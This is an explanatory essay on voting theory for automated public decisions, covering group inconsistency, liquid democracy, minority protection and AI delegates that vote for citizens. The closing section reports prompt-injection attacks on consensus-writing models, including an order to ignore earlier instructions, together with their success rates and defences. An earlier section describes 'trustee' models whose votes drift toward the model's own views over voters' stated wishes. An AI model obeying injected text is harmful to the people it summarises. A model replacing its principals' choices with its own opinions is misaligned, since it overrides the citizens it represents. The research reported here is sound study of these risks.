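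No procedure meets all three. Suppose that out of 101 voters, 50 accept both P and Q, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q, and 49 accept neither. P, Q and "not both" then have 51 supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is rejecting all three, because rejecting "not both" means accepting that P and Q are both true. A similar split creates the same problem for any odd number of voters from three upwards. An even number of voters can divide equally over a proposition, which gives it and its denial the same support.

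The same pattern can produce a budget that doesn't balance. Suppose the city isn't allowed to borrow, so it can cut the road tax and extend the trams only if it closes libraries.

| Resident | Cut the road tax? | Extend the trams? | Close libraries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A council could live with this result for a while by postponing the trams or calling another vote. Software that has to set tomorrow's taxes and spending can't delay as easily. If its engineers made every result binding, no budget will satisfy them all. If they set a penalty for breaking each result, the software will break whichever carries the smallest penalty. The engineers will then have decided, by setting the penalties, a question that the voters thought they had settled.

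Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Switzerland held at least 50 federal referendums in the five years to March 2026. A machine that treated every past result as still binding would have to check each new vote against all the earlier ones.

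### Choosing which result to give up

Judges can avoid the dilemma by voting only on the premises (whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it) and letting those votes determine the verdict. In the example, the defendant is then liable, though two of the three judges think he isn't. If the employees voted the same way, they would lose their pay rise even though all three of them want to keep it.

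It is also hard to say which questions are the premises. The city could arrive at any of three budgets, depending on which two results it treats as fixed.

| Results the city keeps | What follows |
|---|---|
| Cut the tax, extend the trams | Libraries close |
| Cut the tax, keep the libraries | No new trams |
| Extend the trams, keep the libraries | No tax cut |

Each budget overrides a two-to-one majority. List and Pettit concede that people will disagree about which questions should take priority, because one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. Voting in a fixed order has the same effect if earlier results bind later ones, since they decide the last question before anyone votes on it. The city can at least announce the order before it knows the votes.

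A higher voting threshold avoids contradictions without ranking the issues, for the same reason that it prevents majority cycles. Three linked results can't conflict if each has more than two thirds of the vote, but with 28 linked questions each result needs more than 27/28, or about 96 per cent. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only when nearly everyone agrees will seldom act. A machine would then keep its old settings, which favours the people who like them.

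The city could also let people vote on whole packages. Brams and colleagues suggest that voters might approve as many packages as they find acceptable, or rank them for a Borda count. Both methods let Ann say she wants the cycle lane or the car park but not both. These methods work for three projects, which make eight packages, but ten projects make 1,024. Somebody then has to choose which few go on the ballot, and that person has much of the power the vote was supposed to give to citizens.

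Fritsch looks for a package of decisions that at least half the voters support and that stays as close as possible to the majority's choice on each issue. Voters support a package if they agree with it on at least half the issues. In Anscombe's example, rejecting any one of the three measures raises the number of supporters from two to four, but the fifth voter then loses on every issue, and the outcome matches eight individual opinions instead of nine. Fritsch proves that such a package can always follow the majority on more than half the issues, though with 28 issues it might have to override the majority on 13. The proof is for voters who care equally about every issue. Baharav and colleagues show that if people weigh the issues in just two different ways, every package with majority support may be very far from the majority's choices on the separate issues.

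Limits on what people may propose are simpler. The city could require every spending proposal to name the tax that will rise or the service that will close to pay for it, so that people voting on a new tram line would see how it would be funded. But whoever drafts the proposal chooses the tax or the closure, and a popular tram line could fail because its supporters or opponents paired it with a hated closure. An official or a court would also have to check that the proposed tax or closure would cover the cost.

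The Swiss city of Aarau avoided unaffordable results by fixing the total first. In 2023, it let residents divide 50,000 francs among 33 projects that citizens had proposed (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*). Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects. The winners had to fit within the budget, so voters couldn't approve spending that the city had no money for. This method suits projects that compete for one budget, but it doesn't let voters decide how large that budget should be, which is a large part of the dispute in the city's case.

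### Lending a vote to someone else

Direct votes on everything would take more time and knowledge than most people have. Liquid democracy lets each person either vote on an issue herself or delegate her vote to a proxy. She can pick different proxies for different issues and take her vote back at any time, and a proxy can pass the votes he receives to another proxy. Cara can follow a doctor on exhaust and a cyclist on cycle lanes, instead of having to choose one politician for both. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2020) traces the name to a user called "sayke" on a long-defunct wiki, though Ford and others had proposed similar schemes earlier.

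Major and Preminger list several weaknesses. A vote may be passed on so many times that its final holder uses it against the original voter's wishes. A few "super-gurus" may collect huge numbers of votes. Making delegations public would let an employer check that his staff gave him their votes, but keeping them secret would leave a voter unable to find out what happened to her vote after her proxy passed it on. Major and Preminger would restrict onward delegation and have ordinary voters act in secret but proxies in public. They suggest that the proxies might then as well be formal representatives who cast as many votes as citizens have lent them.

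Liquid democracy can also make contradictory results more likely. Suppose Ben delegates his vote on the road tax to a shopkeeper, on the trams to a tram campaigner and on the libraries to a librarian. Each proxy may have a consistent view of the budget, but between them they could cast Ben's votes for a tax cut, new trams and keeping the libraries open. List and Pettit's theorem shows that a group can be inconsistent even when its voters are consistent, and delegation by subject can make the individual voters inconsistent as well.

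### Long ballots and the people who write them

Besides the 28 propositions, Californian voters in 1990 faced 21 contests for public office and several local measures. Between 7.1 and 16.3 per cent of the Los Angeles voters abstained on each proposition, so on average they answered at least 23 of the 28. Only 1.75 per cent skipped every proposition, 1.72 per cent voted no on all of them, and 0.29 per cent followed every recommendation in the *Los Angeles Times*. Voters therefore coped with many questions at once better than critics of direct democracy might expect, though they may have answered some without understanding them.

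These were also the people who had turned up. Major and Preminger cite research suggesting that too many referendums tire voters and lower turnout. In Aarau, a city with 14,310 eligible voters, 1,703 people took part. Pournaras considers this good turnout for a vote of this kind, though lower than in national referendums. A small budget may not deserve more attention than that. But if the city held such votes every week, its automated system would reflect the preferences of the residents with the most spare time or the most at stake.

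Those who do vote can answer only the question in front of them. Pournaras argues that the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union reduced a complicated choice to two options. After the 2015 Greek referendum on the terms of a bailout, people still disagreed about whether they had voted on leaving the euro or on a mandate to negotiate. More options would have made the answer clearer, but they would also have brought back a problem that a yes-or-no ballot avoids, which is that different voting rules can pick different winners.

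Citizens' initiatives let people outside government write the question put to voters, but drafting a law and collecting signatures have been slow and expensive. Altman, a political scientist who studies direct democracy, warns that AI will soon make initiatives faster, cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft the text, find likely supporters and write a different appeal to each of them. He imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded campaign within days gets a proposal for mass deportations onto the ballot and fills online forums with posts from invented citizens. The measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote, and violent protests follow.

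The story is fiction, and the real cases Altman puts beside it are weaker evidence. The fake recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election was about a candidate rather than a ballot measure, and the Brexit vote came years before today's text generators. Cheap drafting would also help tenants or parents who could not afford a lawyer, which is much of the point of an initiative. But his central worry is sound. The effort of collecting signatures kept poor groups out, but it also limited how many questions voters had to answer and gave opponents time to reply.

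Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated material, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. These measures might expose invented citizens, but they would do little to shorten the ballot. If honest groups use AI to write fifty sound proposals, voters still have fifty to read, and more chances to approve two that can't both be carried out. The city could demand more signatures, which would favour the campaigns with the best software, or cap the number of votes each year and let somebody choose which proposals wait.

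## What protects a minority that keeps losing?

Suppose the city holds 100 yes-or-no votes in a year, and the same 51 of its 100 citizens vote together every time. They win all 100 votes. If influence matched numbers, the other 49 citizens would win about 49 of them. Each vote meets May's conditions, so nobody can point to a single unfair vote. The single transferable vote would give the 49 a share of the seats in one election, but no share of the decisions that follow.

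Human politics gives a minority that keeps losing some informal protection. Councillors trade support, coalitions break up, and people who meet their opponents every week may let them win now and then. But an automated system applies one rule to many cases. A controller that sets every light in the city may make 100 decisions in a minute, and a rule that favours the 51 will favour them each time until somebody changes it.

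### Taking turns

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) describes five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A majority vote would send them to a French restaurant every time, though a fair plan would be French 60 per cent of the time and Indian 40 per cent. Lackner proposes a family of rules that give more weight to people who didn't get their way in past votes. In one of them, each person votes for every option she approves of, and her vote has a weight of 1/(wins + 1), where "wins" is the number of earlier decisions in which an option she voted for was chosen.

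| Dinner | Each French vote | Each Indian vote | French total | Indian total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | French, on a tie-break |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | Indian |

After five dinners, each group has had its share. The same rule would give one of the city's two blocs 51 of the 100 decisions and the other 49.

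Its weakness is that undisputed decisions count as wins. Suppose all five friends agree on the first ten decisions. Everyone's weight falls to 1/11, and the three French-lovers then win the next six disputed dinners before the other two win one. A majority could exploit this by filling the agenda with questions nobody disputes. An automated system would produce the same effect without anyone intending it, because most of its decisions are uncontroversial. In a 2021 sequel, also called *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly prove that any rule based only on the number of past wins, or only on the number of past losses, allows losing streaks of any length.

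Another of Lackner's rules adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after a win. With *n* voters, nobody can lose 2*n* − 2 times in a row. If 100 citizens vote weekly, someone could still lose 197 votes in a row, which would take nearly four years. The guarantee may be more useful in an automated system. Software that used the recorded preferences of 100,000 residents to make a decision every five seconds would reach the limit of 199,998 decisions in under 12 days.

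Perpetual Consensus, one of the two rules Lackner recommends, adds 1 to everyone's weight after each decision and subtracts a total of *n*, the number of voters, from the winners' weights. A unanimous decision normally changes nothing, since each person gains 1 and loses 1. It does shift the balance if some voters have no weight left, because nothing is subtracted from them. Lackner lists it as the only one of his eight rules that is proportional, ignores unanimous decisions and limits losing streaks.

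All these rules give people a reason to misreport their preferences. A resident who wants a measure that is sure to pass can vote against it, still get the result she wants, and keep her weight for later votes. The rules also count a new bench and a new motorway as one win each, so a majority could let the minority decide on benches and keep control of motorways. The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes address this difference in importance by letting people save votes for the issues they care about most, but Lackner objects that a minority then gets its fair share only if it uses its votes shrewdly.

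The case for taking turns is strongest when the two sides want different things. If they disagree instead about a fact, such as which signal plan will cause fewer collisions, giving the losing side its turn means choosing the plan that most people think is more dangerous. Lackner himself warns in a footnote that including minorities may not be beneficial in high-stakes politics, particularly when some voters hold extreme views that harm others.

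### When one formula decides every case

Perpetual voting adjusts how much each person's vote counts from one decision to the next. Many automated systems instead use a fixed formula that scores each option by its features. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gives each feature of the people at risk. They would then average these weights across participants, and the car would choose the option with the highest score.

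Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this averaging affects a minority. They treated each list of weights as an arrow. Two people agree about every case if their arrows point the same way, and about none if they point in opposite directions. If cases are equally likely to vary in any direction, people whose arrows are *d* degrees apart agree on a fraction (180 − d)/180 of them. The figures below apply this to two groups, one with 30 per cent of the population. The last column uses a different kind of average, which came later.

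| Angle between the groups | Disputes the 30% win under simple averaging | Disputes they win under the angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 26% | 30% |
| 150° | 13% | 30% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% |

So the minority gets less than its share even when everyone is honest, and it loses more heavily the more the groups disagree. When the two groups' arrows point in exactly opposite directions, the average is shorter than the majority's arrow but points the same way, so the 51 citizens again win all 100 decisions.

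Strategic reporting makes this worse. The majority can always tilt its reported arrow far enough the other way to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group can gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and almost opposed, no such stable point exists. Taking the median of each weight would stop the misreporting, but the majority would still win every dispute.

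*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed formula that does better. Simple averaging picks the arrow with the smallest total squared straight-line distance from everyone's arrow. The paper's angular mean minimises the total squared angle instead. Suppose two groups are *d* degrees apart and the minority is a fraction α of the population. The chosen arrow then lies *x* degrees from the majority's, where *x* minimises (1 − α)x² + α(d − x)². The minimum is at x = αd, so the minority wins exactly a fraction α of disputes.

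For any number of groups, they prove that a group making up a fraction α of the population will, in the long run, agree with the system on at least a fraction α of all comparisons between options. The proof assumes, as Feffer and colleagues did, that cases are equally likely to vary in any direction. No fixed formula of this kind can guarantee this for every batch of cases. If the options in a batch differ in only one respect, and two groups hold opposite views on it, the formula will agree with one group on every comparison and with the other on none. The shortfall from α shrinks quickly as batches grow.

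The long-run guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it counts comparisons that nobody disputes. Groups 90 degrees apart agree half the time anyway, so a 30 per cent minority could lose every dispute and still get more than its guaranteed share. When there are many small groups, each is guaranteed almost nothing. In one test, on 404 people's views about who should receive a kidney, the guarantee required the system's choices to match each person's in at least 1/404 of the comparisons. The worst-off person got 135 times that, but the system's choices still matched hers only about a third of the time, compared with half for a coin toss.

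The angular mean also treats exact opponents oddly. Suppose 51 citizens want every street faster, 49 want every street slower, and neither group cares about noise. If speed and noise are the only features, the angular mean ranks the plans almost entirely by noise. It can agree with each side about half the time only by using a criterion that neither side cares about. A tie-break determines whether noisier or quieter plans rank higher.

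Baharav and colleagues found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well on the original survey data, because participants mostly agreed. When they kept only the two features that divided people most, simple averaging left at least one person with 0.3 times their entitlement in the kidney data and 0.4 times in the Moral Machine data. The angular mean gave everyone at least 3.3 and 1.9 times their entitlement, and a third method raised those minimums to 76 and 30 times. The third method builds a ranking one option at a time and reduces people's weight as the options they like are placed, much as perpetual voting does from one week to the next. However, it doesn't give residents a fixed list of the system's priorities to look up.

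### A veto in proportion to size

Minorities often care more about avoiding their last choice than about getting their first. In the early 1980s Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group a veto in proportion to its size, so that 30 per cent of voters could rule out roughly the 30 per cent of options they like least. A group with a fraction *q* of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − *q* of the options to that one.

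Suppose the city has ten signal plans, and the 51 and the 49 rank them in opposite orders. The 51 can block a plan if they prefer at least five others to it, so they block their bottom five. The 49 can block a plan only if they prefer at least six others to it, so they block their bottom four, which are the top four of the 51. The only plan left is the fifth choice of the 51 and the sixth choice of the 49. A majority vote would have given the 49 their tenth choice.

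But a voter can rank an option low and still find it tolerable. A resident who would be content with all ten plans has no good reason to veto any of them. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) therefore ask voters which options they find acceptable as well as which they prefer. They aim to work out which options society consents to, leaving the final choice for later. They give three reasons for withholding consent: too few people accept the option, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

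Their first rule keeps Moulin's veto but lets voters use it only against options they find unacceptable. This protects minorities, but an option can survive with little support. The rule they favour compares the number of objectors with the number of voters who accept the option, rather than with the whole electorate, so *s* objectors out of *n* can block a fraction s/(n − s) of the options. An option then needs the acceptance of at least half the voters. In an electorate of 100, 10 objectors can block 11 per cent of the options, which is close to their share of the electorate, and 49 can block 96 per cent.

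Dong and colleagues tested these rules on data that included 319 sets of four AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 sets, requiring only majority acceptance let through an answer that a minority could have vetoed. In 52, the minority veto alone let through an answer that most people found unacceptable. Their favoured rule did neither. However, they assume that voters are honest, and voters who can veto answers by calling them unacceptable have a reason to call more answers unacceptable.

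The stronger veto may also leave no options. Moulin showed that a veto in exact proportion to a group's size is the largest that always leaves at least one. If each of the city's blocs accepts only its own top five plans, the first rule still leaves the fifth choice of the 51, but the favoured rule rejects all ten plans. A legislature could keep debating, but the traffic lights have to run in the meantime, so whoever chooses their default setting decides the outcome.

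### Rights kept off the ballot

The older protection is to exempt some matters from voting. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force the children of Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections". Swiss voters, by contrast, can amend their constitution by referendum, and in 2009 57.5 per cent voted to ban the building of new minarets.

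In an automated system, a right of this kind limits the settings the system may consider. The city could require at least 20 seconds for pedestrians at every crossing and cap the exhaust on every residential street, then let the vote decide among the remaining settings. Giving safety a heavy weight would not provide the same protection, because enough drivers in enough of a hurry could still outweigh it.

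Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build such limits into the training of an AI model. The developer maximises total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. They measure each person's welfare against what that person would get if the system chose at random. The developer can always satisfy a rule that nobody may do worse than this, because choosing at random satisfies it. Stricter limits can conflict. For example, a cap on exhaust in one street may push traffic into another street that has already reached its cap.

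Even if rights guarantee safe crossings and clean enough air to the 49 citizens who lose every vote, those citizens may never get a bench, a bus route or a street closure they asked for. Taking turns would get them some of these, but it would be a poor way to protect anyone's safety, because the other side would still get its way some of the time.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can also conflict with what everybody wants. In an example from Amartya Sen, a racy novel could be read by a prude, by his neighbour or by neither. If each person has the right to decide what he or she reads, the neighbour reads it, although both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Economists call this the liberal paradox.

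Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights don't rank outcomes. People exercise their rights first, which rules some outcomes out, and society chooses among the rest. The prude declines the book and the neighbour reads it, which leaves nothing to vote on. This removes the contradiction, but there is still another outcome that both would prefer.

Allan Gibbard answered that people can waive their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the neighbour promises not to. Sen doubted that a liberal society should enforce such a bargain, because somebody would have to check that the prude was reading the book. He preferred to relax the requirement that society always follow a unanimous preference. A person may prefer that her neighbour read something else and still not want that preference to count, in which case society need not follow the unanimous preference.

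Gibbard also found that rights can clash even without a unanimity condition. Suppose two neighbours may each paint their own front door red or green. One wants the doors to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever the colours are, one neighbour would rather repaint, so no outcome respects both rights if a right means getting the result one prefers. Later writers answered that each neighbour only has a right to choose a colour, whatever the other then does.

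This last answer works well for automated systems. A system that lets each resident operate her own blinds doesn't have to rank the possible results, and a resident who dislikes how her blinds look beside her neighbour's hasn't had her rights violated. The paradox arises when the system makes private choices for people by calculating what they all want. Designers can avoid it by letting each person make the choices that really are private to her.

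### Who writes the limits?

Somebody has to decide what goes on the list of rights, which leads to the same regress that arose over the electorate. If a majority writes the list, it will tend to protect the interests that the majority recognises. If experts or judges write it, the 51 can ask who gave them the authority.

Most constitutions let a majority propose an amendment but make it difficult to pass. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Germany's constitution puts a few principles, including human dignity, beyond amendment. But making amendment difficult protects whatever a constitution already contains, good or bad. The original US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Similarly, the drivers in charge when a traffic system was built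 might have written a minimum speed on main roads into its protected rules.

The city could make protections easier to add than to remove, though some groups will then present the privileges they want as protections. It could also require support from the people a limit protects, such as those who live beside the capped streets, before changing that limit. Reviewing every limit on a fixed date would catch some mistakes.

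Limits in software raise two further difficulties. A constitution can guarantee "safe crossings" and leave the courts to decide what that means, but a signal controller needs an exact crossing time in seconds. An exact time is easier to check than a phrase, though it goes out of date sooner. An engineer can also cut the time from 20 seconds to 12 by editing one line, without an amendment. The limit protects pedestrians only if somebody outside the engineering team can see the current value and has the power to restore the earlier one.

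### Many systems instead of one

A group that keeps losing might prefer to leave and have its own system. Conitzer and colleagues compare this with friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split into two parties, each going to its favourite. Developers could divide people in advance, for instance by country, or collect everyone's preferences first and then group people who agree. A dissatisfied group could also pool its money and build its own system.

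Giving different groups their own systems works well when one person's system has little effect on anyone else. Two households can heat their homes differently, and two language models can give different advice about religion. The 49 then stop losing without any loss to the 51. But a small or poor group may not be able to afford a good system, and Conitzer and colleagues add that splitting up may divide people unnecessarily.

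How much a minority gains from letting each district set its own traffic policy depends largely on where people live. Suppose the city is divided into two districts of 50, with 45 of the 49 people in the minority living in one and four in the other. The number of people on the losing side falls from 49 to nine, counting those four and the five members of the old majority who live among the 45. If the two blocs are spread evenly across the city, dividing it helps almost nobody.

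Other decisions can't be split at all. Two cars approaching a junction from different directions need the same signal controller, and everyone on a street breathes the same air. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a single AI system that the US federal government adopts for all its citizens. They say that adopting two would amount to splitting the country.

Separate systems may also come into conflict. If each district's traffic controller serves only that district's residents, it can shorten their journeys and clean their air by sending through traffic onto the other district's streets. Conitzer and colleagues hope that research on cooperation between AI systems will help prevent such conflicts, but suggest that it may be best to avoid building systems with competing goals. The two districts could agree on how much traffic each must accept, but that would require a joint decision.

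## Can software vote in a citizen's place?

Online votes on public decisions often attract few people. Madrid has let its residents vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, yet only a few proposals have ever received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that has asked the public about Senate bills for more than a decade draws only a few thousand votes on each. César Hidalgo, director of the Center for Collective Learning, discusses both cases in *Augmented Democracy*. He concludes that direct democracy is limited by people's attention rather than by technology, since people can easily vote online but can't study hundreds of proposals.

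His solution, presented in a 2018 TED talk, is to give each citizen a software delegate that predicts how she would vote and can vote for her. She trains it by answering questionnaires and correcting its mistakes, and she may also let it use her reading habits, purchases or social media activity. The delegate combines this data with information about each bill before parliament to predict her vote. The system can publish the total, but only she can see her own delegate's vote.

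Hidalgo compares the system to a dial. At one end, every delegate would copy the vote of the local member of parliament, which would reproduce the democracy people have now. At the other end, delegates would take part in most decisions. For now he recommends only unofficial experiments with no power over policy. When he wrote, Alexa and Siri were the familiar examples, and he thought software was still far from representing people well.

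### Earlier models of voters

Other researchers built simpler software voters for particular decisions. They asked people to choose between pairs of cases, estimated how much weight people gave to each feature, and used the weights to predict new choices. Suppose a resident accepts a two-minute delay to avoid one unit of exhaust but refuses a three-minute delay. Avoiding a unit of exhaust is then worth between two and three minutes to her, so a program can predict that she would vote for a plan that saves four minutes and adds one unit.

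The Moral Machine proposal for self-driving cars worked this way. In principle, every participant's model could have voted in each emergency, but a car would not have time to run the vote, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance.

WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, used a separate model of each voter's views. A Pittsburgh charity had to decide which organisation should receive each food donation. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients built their own models, either by comparing pairs of possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. A human dispatcher saw the highest-scoring organisations and made the final choice.

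Rachel Freedman and colleagues gave people's predicted preferences a smaller role in a study of kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and used the answers to score patients by age, drinking habits and general health. Their algorithm first looked for the swaps that would allow the most transplants, and used the scores only to break ties.

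Each of these systems handles one kind of decision, and its designers chose the list of features. Language models can read a proposal on any subject, so researchers can now test Hidalgo's broader idea.

### Predicting one person's choices

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then tested how well the models predicted the other half's choices. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and three others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

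They also compared the models with a rule that assumes left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose proposals from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model at least 80 per cent. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 per cent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

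This is good evidence that software can detect differences of opinion within a party. It is weaker evidence for personal delegates, because the models had only a short profile of each test volunteer, with details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. They would have cast the same votes for any two people with the same profile. The models were more accurate for left-wing and university-educated volunteers. In some cases they changed their answer more than 30 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

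A delegate is most useful for proposals that its owner has never considered. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) therefore treats predicting the owner's view of such proposals as a delegate's first requirement. In one test, GPT-3.5 used some of each volunteer's choices to predict others, including choices that involved new proposals. These predictions improved the estimate of the group's preferences more than predictions from profiles alone did.

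A model's predictions improved the estimates for the whole group most when the sample was tiny. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how often the full group chose each proposal. Adding the model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. A city can easily survey 1,000 residents, so it may gain much less from such predictions.

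Gudiño-Rosero also built software representatives for 138 lawmakers from six Swiss parties, each drawing on the lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. For 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, another model wrote a joint statement for each party from its lawmakers' programs. The programs then rated how well this statement and the party's own press release represented them. The joint statement clearly reached more of the party's factions than the press release did in 10 of 12 cases for the Social Democrats, but in only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

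No lawmaker took part in the rating, however. Gudiño-Rosero compared the programs' ratings of the press releases with ratings that a model derived from the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.22 for the People's Party. The joint statements may therefore suit the simulated lawmakers better than the real ones, particularly on the right.

### Why accurate delegates can produce the wrong result

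Suppose 52 per cent of citizens favour a measure, and each delegate has a 70 per cent chance of voting as its owner would, independently of the others.

| Citizens | Delegates voting yes | Delegates voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 52% in favour | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 48% against | 14.4% | 33.6% |
| Total | 50.8% | 49.2% |

The measure still passes, because independent errors shrink the majority's lead but don't reverse it. In a city of 100,000 voters, chance would seldom move the yes vote by more than 0.3 of a percentage point. But if the delegates share a bias that makes each two percentage points less likely to vote yes, the yes vote falls to 48.8 per cent and the measure fails. The delegates are still right 69.9 per cent of the time, so a test of individual accuracy would hardly detect the change.

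Delegates can also produce the wrong result by predicting one side better than the other. Suppose 48 per cent of citizens favour a measure and their delegates are right 80 per cent of the time, while the opponents' delegates are right 70 per cent of the time. The measure gets 38.4 per cent of the vote from its supporters' delegates and 15.6 per cent from opponents' delegates who vote wrongly, so it passes with 54 per cent even though most citizens oppose it. If delegates predicted graduates better than other people, as the Brazilian models did, graduates would tend to gain on any issue that divided the two groups.

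Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for unequal errors in language models' predictions of votes in three American presidential elections. They tested two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1, on profiles of nearly 11,000 people who had told a national survey how they voted. Each profile listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly. The Democratic share of the vote was off by 1.4 points in Llama's predictions and by 3.1 in Claude's, an error large enough to reverse a result of 52 to 48.

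Larger errors within groups partly cancelled out in these totals. The table shows the error, in percentage points, in Claude's prediction of each group's Democratic share. A minus sign means Claude predicted too few Democratic votes.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

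The predictions exaggerated real differences, making the gap between men and women about three times as large as in the survey. When the profile contained only gender, Claude assigned all the men to one candidate and all the women to the other.

Qi and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking Claude five times about each voter and taking the majority answer made no difference, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 per cent of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made the results worse. For Native Americans in 2020, the error rose from 12 points to 26, although the survey included only 89 of them.

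Leaving facts out of the profile sometimes reduced Claude's errors for particular groups. When the profile omitted gender, the largest error for either gender fell by 42 per cent, and when it omitted education, the largest error for any education level fell by 64 per cent. But when it omitted race, Claude's estimate for black voters went from nearly right to 18.5 points too low. Overall accuracy barely changed in any of these tests. Designers therefore can't rely on a simple rule about which facts to hide, and would have to check the predictions for each group against real votes.

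Rounding can cause a similar exaggeration. If everyone in a group has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and each delegate casts the more likely vote, the whole group votes yes. Counting 0.6 of a vote for each person would give the correct total. For Claude, the two methods gave group totals that differed by at most 1.5 points, because its answers hardly ever varied.

### Present wishes or long-term interests?

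Even if software could predict perfectly, someone would have to decide what it should predict. Political theorists call a representative a delegate if she votes as her constituents would, and a trustee if she votes for whatever she judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. Software could play either role. As a trustee, it would resemble Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition applied to one voter at a time.

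Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles. They used a language model to invent 100 American voters, then had four models vote on their behalf. The models voted on policies about subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, and about contested ones, such as immigration. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how much a yes and a no would each benefit the voter in the short and long term, and a formula combined the estimates.

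Suppose a road charge scores 40 for a driver in the short term and 70 in the long term, while keeping the roads free scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, both options score 55. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the vote, because any extra weight on the long term produces a yes to the charge and any extra weight on the short term produces a no.

When the formula favoured the long term, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, in line with expert opinion. But support for more immigration, on which experts do not agree, also rose, from 59 to 92 per cent. Across contested policies, the votes moved towards the answers the models gave when no voter was mentioned. Republican voters' predicted choices matched those answers only 19 per cent of the time, but the votes trustees cast for them matched 62 per cent of the time. For Democrats, the figure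 fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

It is hard to tell whether the trustees were wiser or just more opinionated, because the models' own answers matched the experts' on every subject where experts agree. A model that replaced each voter's opinion with its own would have produced much the same pattern. The voters were also invented, so nobody can ask them whether the trustees served them well. A city could reasonably let residents choose a trustee, but it shouldn't assign them one without telling them, especially if the change mostly affects one party's supporters.

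### Attacks on delegates

A delegate that reads proposals is exposed to prompt-injection attacks, in which somebody puts instructions to a language model into a text that the model has to process. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on models that write consensus statements, rather than on voting delegates. The models summarised what small groups of British participants thought about public policy, and he replaced one opinion in each group with an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

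With Llama 3.1, the attacks changed the position of the consensus statement in 58 per cent of cases. Direct orders worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, and statements for evenly divided groups were the easiest to change. A detector caught 99 per cent of the attacks without flagging any genuine opinion, but deleting them reduced the failure rate only to 48 per cent, because the model was still bad at identifying the majority view. Summarising each opinion in a fixed format, and training the model to count the two sides before writing, reduced the rate to 20 per cent. These defences also changed about 15 per cent of the statements that nobody had attacked.

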